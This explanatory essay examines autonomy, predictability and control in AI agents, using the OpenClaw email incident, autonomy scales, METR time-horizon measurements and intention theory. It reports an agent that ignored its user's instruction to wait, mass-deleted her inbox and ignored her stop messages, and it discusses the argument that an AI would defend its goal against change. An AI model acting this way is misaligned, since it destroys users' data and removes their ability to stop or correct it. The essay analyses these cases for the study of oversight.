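# Autonomy, predictability and controllability in AI systems

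## Why autonomy, predictability, control and responsibility are linked

An AI system is autonomous to the degree that it selects and carries out its actions without direction from a given party, such as its user or the company that built it. People want autonomous AI because it saves them work. Their usual worry is that a system acting on its own is harder to predict, that an unpredictable system is harder to control, and that there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the damage it does. In *Responsible Autonomy*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2017) saw AI systems starting to make decisions without direct human control and asked for a clear chain of responsibility from each decision back to the people behind it, including users, owners, manufacturers and developers.

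### Models, agents and tools

Most of the systems now at issue start from a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. When someone types a question, the model produces an answer, but by itself it only produces text. It can write a correct command for deleting an email, but the email won't be deleted unless something else runs the command.

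A tool is ordinary software that a model can request to use, such as a mailbox search, a web browser or a command line. To call a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and a surrounding program, called the harness, runs it. The harness then adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. For example, an email assistant might request the twenty newest messages, receive their subject lines, identify the newsletters, and request that the mail program archive them.

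An AI system that repeats that cycle until the job is finished is an agent. Simon Willison, a programmer and co-creator of the Django web framework, defines such an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and decides for itself how to get what the user wants. More broadly, an agent is an AI system that acts through tools or a body, over several steps, to achieve a goal, so a warehouse robot can be one too.

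Nobody writes down an agent's steps in advance. Each request depends on what the last one returned, which may be an email or web page that no person has looked at.

### The email agent of February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent released in November 2025. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, it runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. It is most useful when it has full access to its owner's inbox, calendar and browser and can execute programs. It also connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp, so the owner can message it from elsewhere.

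Summer Yue, who directs alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, had an AI agent running on a Mac mini. She tried it on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble, then used it on her real one. In posts on X that Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, she said she had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting mail in bulk anyway. Her screenshot shows the notes the agent wrote beside its commands. One, headed "Nuclear option", is for a command that moves everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it is on a list of messages to keep. Another is an instruction to keep looping until all the old mail is gone.

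Yue had only her phone with her. At six in the evening she asked the agent what was going on, and over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Reports differ on how much she lost. Windows Central reported hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported the whole inbox.

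Yue's explanation involves the model's context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. Everything the agent handles counts towards that limit, including the owner's instructions and every email that a search returns. When a session nears the limit, OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary so that work can continue, a step its developers call compaction. According to the project's current documentation, OpenClaw's *Compaction*, recent messages stay unchanged and the full transcript remains on disk, where the model no longer sees it. Yue says her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process while the task of clearing the inbox remained. OpenClaw's developers have since added measures to preserve the user's current request during compaction, but they still warn that older details and pending requests can be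 lost.

That explanation may be incomplete. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's configuration files. She told another user that she might have missed one and had not yet worked this part out.

The stop messages probably failed for a more mundane reason, which is that OpenClaw passed them to the model as ordinary text instead of treating them as commands to halt. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported that readers told Yue a plain "stop" was hard-coded into OpenClaw, but her messages were longer. In the release notes for version 2026.2.24, OpenClaw (2026) announced that "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" would now also halt a run if the phrase made up the whole message. The current help page, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also lists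 "Stop don't do anything". The release notes do not mention Yue, but the phrases are hers and the version number is the date of the day after her posts, which suggests that OpenClaw did not recognize them as stop commands when she sent them in February.

This episode involves all four properties. The agent had autonomy, since it chose its searches and deletions without direction from Yue. Predictability is how well a given observer can foresee a given feature of a system's behaviour. Yue, an expert who had run weeks of successful tests, did not foresee the deletions. Controllability is how far a given party can get a system to behave as that party wants, in time. Yue had almost no control from her phone, and she had plenty once she was at the Mac mini, but that was some minutes too late. Responsibility concerns who has to answer for what happened.

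Yue blamed herself and called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asked whether the fault lay with the user, the developer or the lack of regulation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists Peter Steinberger among the alleged developers of the system, and Yue both as a person who deployed it and as a person it harmed. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, discussed the case at an industry congress in Barcelona. She fears what she calls accountability laundering, where a company avoids responsibility for a harm by blaming the algorithm. She was thinking of agents that arrange people's medical appointments, where a mistake could matter more than a lost inbox.

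### The argument in four steps

Behind much of the worry about cases like Yue's lies a chain of reasoning that people seldom spell out. It goes like this:

1. The more autonomy a system has, the less predictable it is.
2. What people cannot predict, they cannot control.
3. Nobody is responsible for what nobody could foresee or control.
4. So the more autonomy a system has, the less anyone is responsible for what it does.

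Autonomy seems to make agents less predictable because a person who approves every step knows what each one will be, while an agent working without approvals takes steps that depend on material the person has never seen. Anthropic raises the related concern that an agent with less human oversight has more room to misread what its user meant. Mistakes can also accumulate. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman in February 2026 that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over a twenty-step workflow. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all twenty steps right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

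Control is thought to need prediction because, to prevent an action, somebody has to see it coming or at least recognise it early enough to step in. Yue recognised the deletions only once they had started, and by then she was losing more mail every minute.

The premise about responsibility generalises two excuses that people commonly accept, "I couldn't have known" and "there was nothing I could do". If both are true of everyone involved, including the user and the developer, it seems unfair to blame any of them, even though somebody has suffered a loss and wants someone to answer for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

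The conclusion is about human responsibility and leaves open whether the agent itself could be responsible for anything. Someone who thinks it could would still want to know whether the people who built it and switched it on are responsible.

Premise 1 and the conclusion are about degrees, but the two premises between them are about what people cannot do at all. A system can become less predictable without becoming completely unpredictable, so for the conclusion to follow, the middle premises must also be stated in degrees: the less people can predict a system, the less they can control it, and the less they can foresee and control, the less responsible they are.

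The argument also has to be about the same people throughout, because a system can be unpredictable or uncontrollable for one person but not for another. Yue did not expect her instruction to vanish. Tom's Hardware reported that several people who commented on her posts thought it was bound to, because she had typed it into the chat and had not saved it in the memory file, which survives compaction. They had the benefit of hindsight, but a developer may still easily foresee something that a user cannot. Yue's own control also changed completely between her phone and her keyboard.

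Anyone who accepts all of this must either keep approving an agent's steps, and lose most of the benefit of having one, or let it run and put up with harms that nobody is responsible for. Breeanna Whitehead, who runs an AI operations consultancy, told Goldman that some people trust their agents too much and end up fixing their mistakes, while others check every output and wonder why AI feels like extra work.

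### Why goals might break the chain

People have the same difficulty with each other and mostly cope with it. A manager who hands a project to a colleague does not know which emails the colleague will send, whom they will call, or in what order they will do things. But the manager knows what the colleague is trying to do, and that is usually enough to predict roughly where the project will end up, notice when it has gone off course, and correct it with a short conversation. The manager can be surprised by individual steps and still have control of the project.

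Some dealings with agents already look like this. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that he had given an agent the job of getting his clothes picked up for dry cleaning. The agent emailed the cleaner, settled the logistics and the timing, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup, and let him know when it was over. It would have been hard to guess the part about the doorbell camera. That the clothes would go to the cleaner, if all went well, was easy to guess, because it was the point of the exercise. (Greenstein was no enthusiast for leaving agents alone. He compared them to toddlers and said OpenClaw was not yet mature enough to be a trusted part of people's lives.)

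The manager knows something about the colleague's goals, plans and intentions. A goal is a state of the world towards which a system's behaviour is organised, such as clean clothes or an empty inbox. A plan is a partly filled-in series of steps chosen to reach a goal. An intention is a goal or plan the system is committed to, so that it persists over time and limits what the system considers next. Philosophers developed the theory of intention with humans in mind, and whether a language model in a loop has intentions in the same sense is open to dispute.

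If agents do have something close enough to a goal, more than one of the links between autonomy, predictability, control and responsibility could fail. A person who knows an agent's goal may be able to predict the outcome without predicting the steps, so more freedom over the steps need not make the outcome less predictable. A person who can set or change the goal may have control without choosing a single action. And somebody who gave an agent its goal with a fair idea of what would follow can't easily claim that they couldn't have known.

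In Yue's case, compaction preserved the aim of clearing out old mail but lost the condition about asking first. An observer who knew only the aim could have predicted deletions, but not that they would start without her approval. A human assistant who had agreed to ask first would normally keep to that however many emails they had to read, and the word "intention" is meant to describe this persistence.

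When Yue asked the agent afterwards what had happened, it produced an apology and wrote itself a permanent rule: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." The rule went into the memory file, where compaction could not remove it. Under this rule, Yue would have to review one plan instead of several hundred deletions, which is much easier, provided the agent then follows the plan.

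## Autonomy and how it is measured

The rule that Yue's agent wrote into its memory file would make it less autonomous in one respect, because it would need her approval for a plan, but it would still choose its own searches and word its own commands. The rule would not change the agent's independence from OpenClaw's developers, who had no say over the inbox either way. Any statement of how autonomous a system is must therefore specify whom it is independent of, which decisions are at issue, and where it is working.

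An agent may run for hours without its user and still depend entirely on a company that can withdraw the model at short notice. Greenstein's dry-cleaning agent decided how to confirm the pickup, but not whether the clothes needed cleaning. The same model has far more autonomy with a command line and no approval step than in a chat window.

Definitions of autonomy differ partly because researchers attribute it to different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) treats it as the capacity to operate without external guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes it as an "emergent characteristic of a deployment" that depends on the model, the product around it and how closely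 the user supervises. Anthropic's definition fits Yue's case best, since her agent waited for approval in one inbox but not in another.

An agent's autonomy rating also depends on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system. An agent that checked every step with a second agent would therefore rate as having little autonomy, even if no human reviewed any of those steps.

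Autonomy differs from automation, though the two are easily confused. A dishwasher automates a job completely, but its manufacturer chose every step of the cycle. Autonomy is also separate from capability, meaning how well a system can do a task. A model may do very well on benchmarks and still have to consult its user before each action. Intelligence does not determine autonomy either. A brilliant employee may need a signature for every purchase, while a robot vacuum cleaner moves around the house unattended.

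### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw et al., 2013) argues that people use "autonomy" for two different properties, and that a system can have one without the other. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help. Self-directedness is the freedom to decide what to do, which can extend to choosing one's own goals.

A passenger lift is highly self-sufficient. It answers calls, lines itself up with each floor and can run for months without help, but it goes only where people send it. The reverse would be an agent built on a weak model, with a bank card, no approval prompts and the single instruction to make some money. It would be free to decide almost everything, but would probably need human help within hours.

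An agent becomes more self-sufficient when its developer ships a better model, even if it gains no new freedom. If a user switches off the approval prompts, the agent becomes more self-directed but no better at its job. Anyone who claims that more autonomy makes a system less predictable therefore needs to specify which kind of autonomy they mean, because a system that has become better at a task may well be easier to predict.

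### Choosing the means and choosing the goal

When engineers call a robot autonomous, they normally mean that it decides how to reach a goal someone else has set. For example, a delivery robot may choose any route to the address it is given.

Immanuel Kant had a more demanding idea of autonomy. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he called a will autonomous when it gives itself its own law, and heteronomous when it takes its law from something else, which for Kant includes a person's own appetites as well as other people's orders. By that standard the delivery robot has no autonomy, however well it plans its route. Kant thought the only law a rational will could give itself was the moral law, which is the same for every rational being, so autonomy in his sense does not mean freedom to adopt any goal.

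The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), borrowed the idea in a looser form and asked whether an AI could decide for itself what its goal or principle of action will be. Much of the literature on the risks of advanced AI implies that it would not. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, among others, reasoned that an AI with a final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake, judges every option by how far it advances that goal, including the option of replacing the goal. An AI that replaced its goal would stop working towards the old one, and because it can judge the change only by the old goal, the change will almost always look bad. On this view, a machine built to make paperclips would protect that goal.

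Totschnig objected that this view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals are. It treats a goal as stored apart from everything else the AI knows, and so unaffected by what the AI learns. But a general AI, one able to deal with any subject, has to understand its goal in terms of its model of the world, which changes as it learns. The AI may then modify the goal itself.

People sometimes go through something similar. Suppose a woman has lived to do God's will and then stops believing in God. Her goal refers to something she no longer thinks exists, so she can't use it to decide what to live for next. She gives up the goal for that reason, not because she has worked out that giving it up would serve it.

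This seems a good reply to anyone who says that a rational agent's final goal cannot change. It is less clear whether such a change would amount to autonomy. An AI whose concepts had broken down might just pursue whatever in its new picture of the world came closest to the old goal. Or the goal might drift as a side effect of learning, in which case the AI would no more have given itself a law than a person does when their taste in wine changes with age. To be autonomous in anything like Kant's sense, the AI would have to adopt the new goal for reasons it accepts. People do this, or believe they do, and it is hard to see why no machine ever could.

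Current agents don't fit either side's description very well. Their users can usually replace the goal by typing another sentence, and what other goals the agents might have depends on how one attributes goals to machines. The scales engineers use to rate autonomy measure how much a system may do before a person steps in, not what its final goals are.

### Scales of levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea machines. In the version usually cited, the human does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and reports afterwards, always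 at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

That works well for a single decision, but an agent makes hundreds of them in one job. It may edit files at level 7 and delete them only with permission, at level 5. The upper levels also mix up how much a machine may do with how much it tells people about what it did. Bradshaw and colleagues listed the usefulness of such levels as one of their seven myths about autonomous systems.

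Feng and colleagues built their five levels around the user's role instead. They illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and one agent, whose model, tools and computer stay the same. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it while the agent suggests search queries or completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The two split the work, and the user can edit the agent's plan or take over its part at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the research, and the user comments, asks for changes or pauses it, but may have no way to take over.

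At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when the consequences are serious. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can do little more than hit an emergency stop. The agent's abilities are the same at every level, so the example supports the claim that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, which need not rise as models improve.

However, the roles describe a design, and an agent may not follow it. Yue set herself up as an approver but found within minutes that she was an observer without a working stop button.

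In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil give each system two ratings, one for what it can do and one for what its organisation allows it to do. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task but still need approval for it.

| Level | Capability (C1 to C5) | Permission (A1 to A5) | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when someone calls it | Does single, local tasks on request | Hands on |
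| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Advises, while people do the acting | Instructions on |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Carries out multi-step tasks under supervision | Eyes on |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step | Mind on |
| 5 | Runs and adapts a whole operation | Makes decisions within policies that people set beforehand | Mind off |

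Assessors first rate the system's capability, which limits how much permission it can be given. Then they consider what could go wrong, whether anyone could undo it and who would be accountable, and choose a level of permission at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign. The choice depends heavily on whether mistakes are reversible. A coding agent's changes to a source-control repository are easy to undo because the repository keeps earlier versions, but commands to an industrial chemical process are not. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

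The ceiling on permission is debatable. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can only use a calculator but works through sums in the background all day with nobody watching. They rate it high on autonomy, yet it seems harmless. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may get more freedom if its scope is narrow, but this is hard to reconcile with their table, which ties each capability level to a maximum permission. A permission rating also shares a weakness with Feng's roles because it records what an organisation has decided rather than what the agent does.

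### The length of task a model can complete

The most widely quoted measurement of autonomous AI assesses self-sufficiency. METR, a research non-profit, gives AI agents a set of mostly software tasks and records which ones they finish without help. It also times skilled people on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take to complete tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts.

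In METR's original method, the analyst fits a curve for each model that relates its probability of success, p, to the time t that a person needs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's general ability and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). With illustrative values of α = 3 and β = 0.5, and time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. For an 80% success rate from the same model, the left-hand side is log 4, about 1.39, and the horizon falls to a little over nine minutes. The horizon can therefore be much shorter than the headline figure when the user needs a success rate above 50%.

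A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on individual tasks. METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have grown very quickly, from about four minutes for GPT-4 to an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate and did not take the exact number literally. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

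It has since added longer ones. The newest results are in a 20 November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) on the model capabilities that matter for AI research and development. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold a year.

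The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that human times are missing or unusable for 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier set. METR used expert values instead. The gap was worst among the long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced that set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that the human times in the November update are mostly estimates.

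*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

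The hours in METR's measure describe how hard a task is for a person. METR says they are not the time an agent can be left alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are also tidy, with full instructions and, in the original set, a result that software can check.

Ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style projections with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. He puts the time horizon on that work, at 80% success, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The projections were 33 and 41 times longer, or roughly nine hours and six. Coping with poorly specified work is evidently a large part of self-sufficiency, and the benchmark was never meant to capture it.

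### How much autonomy people give agents

A model that can finish a week's work alone may still stop every minute to ask permission. The best evidence on how often this happens is Anthropic's study from February 2026. Much of it concerns Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions Anthropic could follow in full. Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

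The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile duration, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall may have come from a doubling of the user base and people going back to more tightly defined work after the holidays.

As users gained experience, they more often let Claude run with every action approved automatically, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is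 plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. And since Claude Code asks for approval by default, some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect when users changed the setting.

The agent also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. These figures don't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

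Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise. In the terms of Bradshaw and colleagues, the models' self-sufficiency exceeds their self-directedness. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns lengthened gradually, without jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that people were giving existing models more autonomy. Another is that those turns had reached only about 42 minutes, while METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take people nearly five hours. This gap is very weak evidence, because an agent that works seven times faster than a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Anthropic also warned that the two figures are not directly comparable.

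Turn length is a rough guide to autonomy because other factors also affect it. Turns get shorter when a model runs faster or when a job is split between several agents working at once, but neither change reduces autonomy. A long turn may be a single routine command that takes half an hour to run.

Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls from other companies' software for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The most autonomous calls were not always the riskiest. Routine checks on whether a computer system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. About 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The first figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, but a person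 may also have reviewed results later in a part of the customer's system that Anthropic couldn't see.

### Autonomy as information

Every measure described so far depends on someone's judgement about what counts as help, permission or involvement. In *Autonomy: An information theoretic perspective* (2008), Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed a purely mathematical alternative, in which a system is autonomous roughly to the extent that its own present state determines what it does next.

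Let S be the system's state, S′ its next state and E the state of its environment. The entropy H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next state in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(S′;S) is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once an observer knows S. That gives two measures:

A* = I(S′;S) = H(S′) − H(S′|S)

A = I(S′;S|E) = H(S′|E) − H(S′|S,E)

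The vertical bar means "given". A* leaves the environment out, while A measures what the system's state adds for an observer who already knows the environment. Four systems, each with one bit of state, show how the measures behave. In each, S is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and E is an independent fair bit.

| System | Rule for the next state | A* | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating clock | S′ = 1 − S | 1 | 1 |
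| Copier | S′ = E | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | S′ is a fresh random bit | 0 | 0 |
| Combiner | S′ = S XOR E | 0 | 1 |

An observer who doesn't know the clock's present state has one bit of uncertainty about its next state, and learning the present state removes all of it. Knowing the environment doesn't change this, so both measures equal 1. The copier's present state doesn't help predict its next one, so A* is 0. A is also 0, because knowing E is enough to know S′. The coin's next state remains uncertain by one full bit whatever the observer knows, so both measures are 1 − 1 = 0.

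XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. A lamp with a push-button works this way. E is whether someone presses the button, and each press switches the lamp on or off. If a press is as likely as not, the lamp's present state alone doesn't help predict its next state, so A* is 0. If we also know whether the button was pressed, the present state determines the next one, so A is 1. But the environment contributes equally, since I(S′;E|S) is also 1. Bertschinger and colleagues recognised that in such cases the next state can't be attributed to the system or the environment alone.

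They recommended A for a system that cannot influence its environment and A* for one that fully controls it. This difference in control matters, for example, when an agent saves a note to a file and later acts on it. If the file counts as part of the environment, E, then the agent's past affects its future only through E, so A does not count the note's influence towards the agent's autonomy, whereas A* does.

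The coin's next state doesn't depend on its environment or on its own past, so nothing about the coin determines it. On these measures, autonomy is a kind of self-determination, and randomness doesn't add to it. Developers can make a language model's choice of words more random by raising a setting called temperature, but this would make its behaviour harder to predict without making the model more autonomous.

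One objection to these measures is that an alternating clock gets the maximum score. A clock has no goals and chooses nothing, and few people would call it autonomous in any sense that matters for control or blame. The alternating clock scores only one bit, but a higher score wouldn't establish autonomy either, since a clock hand that steps through 1,024 positions scores ten. A* can also give a system a lower score for responding to its environment. An assistant that changes its plans when new email arrives may score lower than one that ignores the inbox, although the first is the one people would trust to work alone. The measures capture independence from the environment, but an autonomous agent also has to respond to its environment in pursuit of a goal.

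These measures are awkward to apply to a language-model agent for another reason. If the agent's state S is the text in its context window, and each step adds to that text, the next state S′ contains S. Until compaction removes something, I(S′;S) therefore equals H(S), whatever the agent does. Worse, the text includes the user's instructions, so an agent that obeyed them completely would count as determining itself unless the analyst moved them from S to E. Where to draw the line between S and E depends on whom the agent is supposed to be autonomous from, which the mathematics does not specify.

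## Goals, plans and intentions in machines

Bertschinger and colleagues proposed measures of autonomy that do not take goals into account, so an alternating clock can get the maximum score. But knowing a system's goal helps an observer predict the system's behavior, and knowing its plans and intentions helps in other ways.

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to 14 Mill Lane. An observer who knows this goal can say where the parcel should end up, and one who also knows the plan can say that the robot will go by the footbridge. But the goal and the plan aren't enough to predict what the robot will do if the bridge is crowded or somebody hands it a more urgent parcel. That also depends on how committed the robot is to the delivery and to the route, and this commitment is what an intention adds to a goal and a plan. The robot might switch bridges at the first sign of a crowd but refuse every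 other errand until it has made the delivery.

### What intentions do for people

The most influential account of intention is in the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as parts of larger plans. People need these plans because they can't think everything through at the last moment.

Suppose a woman decides on Monday to go to a meeting at one o'clock on Thursday. She can then stop weighing the meeting against other uses of her time and start working out how to get there. Her intention also has what Bratman called "a characteristic stability or inertia" (quoted in Makowski, 2016, *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*). She can still change her mind, but she would normally need a new reason to reconsider, such as news that her child is ill. The intention also filters out conflicting options. If a friend suggests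 lunch across town at half past twelve that day, she can say no without comparing the merits of the lunch and the meeting.

A desire does none of this by itself. She may want to go to both, but she can't sensibly intend to.

Plans are usually partial. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes someone who plans to buy a book and also plans to spend all her cash at lunch. The plans are compatible as long as she hasn't decided how to pay for the book, but they conflict if she decides to pay in cash. An observer who learned her whole plan in the morning still wouldn't know how she was going to pay, because she wouldn't have decided yet.

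Makowski points out that Bratman set aside cases in which people abandon an intention without reconsidering it. If Yue's explanation is right, something similar happened to her email agent, which lost the instruction to ask first without weighing it against the job of clearing the inbox.

### Intentions as data in a program

Bratman and colleagues also turned the theory into a belief-desire-intention design for artificial agents. In this design, an agent's program keeps separate records of what the agent believes, wants and intends. It has a library of recipes for getting things done, and a recipe becomes one of the agent's plans only when the agent adopts it.

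A delivery robot built this way might start with the intention to deliver a parcel by noon. One component, the means-end reasoner, proposes two routes, one by the footbridge and one by the road bridge. Another component monitors the surroundings and proposes stopping at a charging point that has just become free. A filter compares each proposal with the robot's existing intentions and discards the charging stop, which would make the parcel late. The robot then deliberates only about the two bridges, and its choice becomes a new intention. Filtering saves effort as long as checking whether options are compatible takes much less computation than deliberating about them.

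But the robot should not ignore the charging point if its battery is about to die. The design therefore includes a filter override, a set of conditions under which the robot considers an option even though it is incompatible with the current plan. The robot may still decide to keep its plan. If the conditions are too broad, the robot will spend its time reconsidering, and if they are too narrow, it will carry on despite serious trouble.

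Bratman and colleagues did not specify these conditions. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider an intention whenever an incompatible option is valuable enough in a respect the agent can check with almost no effort. An email agent, for example, might check whether its owner has just sent it a message.

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put commitment into formal logic. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, focused on the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set it out, an agent has a persistent goal that p if:

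- it believes that p is not yet true;
- it has chosen that p should become true later; and
- it will not give up that choice before it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of doing it right after believing that one is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes things the agent does by accident.

An agent with the persistent goal of emptying an inbox would carry on until it believed that the inbox was empty or could not be emptied. An order from its owner to stop would not give it either belief. However, Cohen and Levesque also allow an intention to depend on an agent's other beliefs, so a designer could have the agent keep the goal only while it believes its owner wants the inbox emptied.

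In 1992 another computer scientist, Munindar Singh, pointed out some odd consequences of their logic. One was that nobody could intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal has to be something the agent believes is not yet the case, and a lumberjack who has just swung an axe believes that she has just swung it. Creel and colleagues fixed this by attaching an expected result to each action, so that the second blow is meant to make a deeper cut than the first. Singh also found that an agent's persistent goals could be guaranteed to come true without the agent doing anything about them. To prevent this, Creel and colleagues also assumed that agents do not put things off for ever.

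In a program with a belief-desire-intention design, anyone with access to the code and its data can look up what the agent intends, and engineers can try to verify that it will act accordingly. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson et al., 2023) contrasts this with agents that learn from data. Training a neural network sets the values of a very large number of parameters, none of which is labelled as an intention. Claims that such a system has goals or intentions need some other justification.

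### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people are justified in ascribing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. He called this way of predicting things the intentional stance. A person could in principle predict a chess computer's moves by tracing the currents through its circuits, but it is far easier to suppose that the computer wants to win and ask what a good player would do.

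*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behavior by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves one way or the other. To score it, MacDermott and colleagues imagine a whole range of mice for which the cheese matters but which differ in how reliably they get it. Each imaginary mouse gets the cheese with a certain frequency and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the model includes no unnecessary assumptions. They then choose the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one:

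score = E[log p(move)] − log(1/n)

Here p(move) is the probability the imaginary mouse assigns to the move the real mouse makes, E is the average over the real mouse's behaviour, and n is the number of available moves, which is two. The logarithms are natural.

If the real mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does too. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, about −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

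| Real mouse | Average log-probability under the best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for the cheese 80% of the time | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Always heads for the cheese | 0 | 0.69 |
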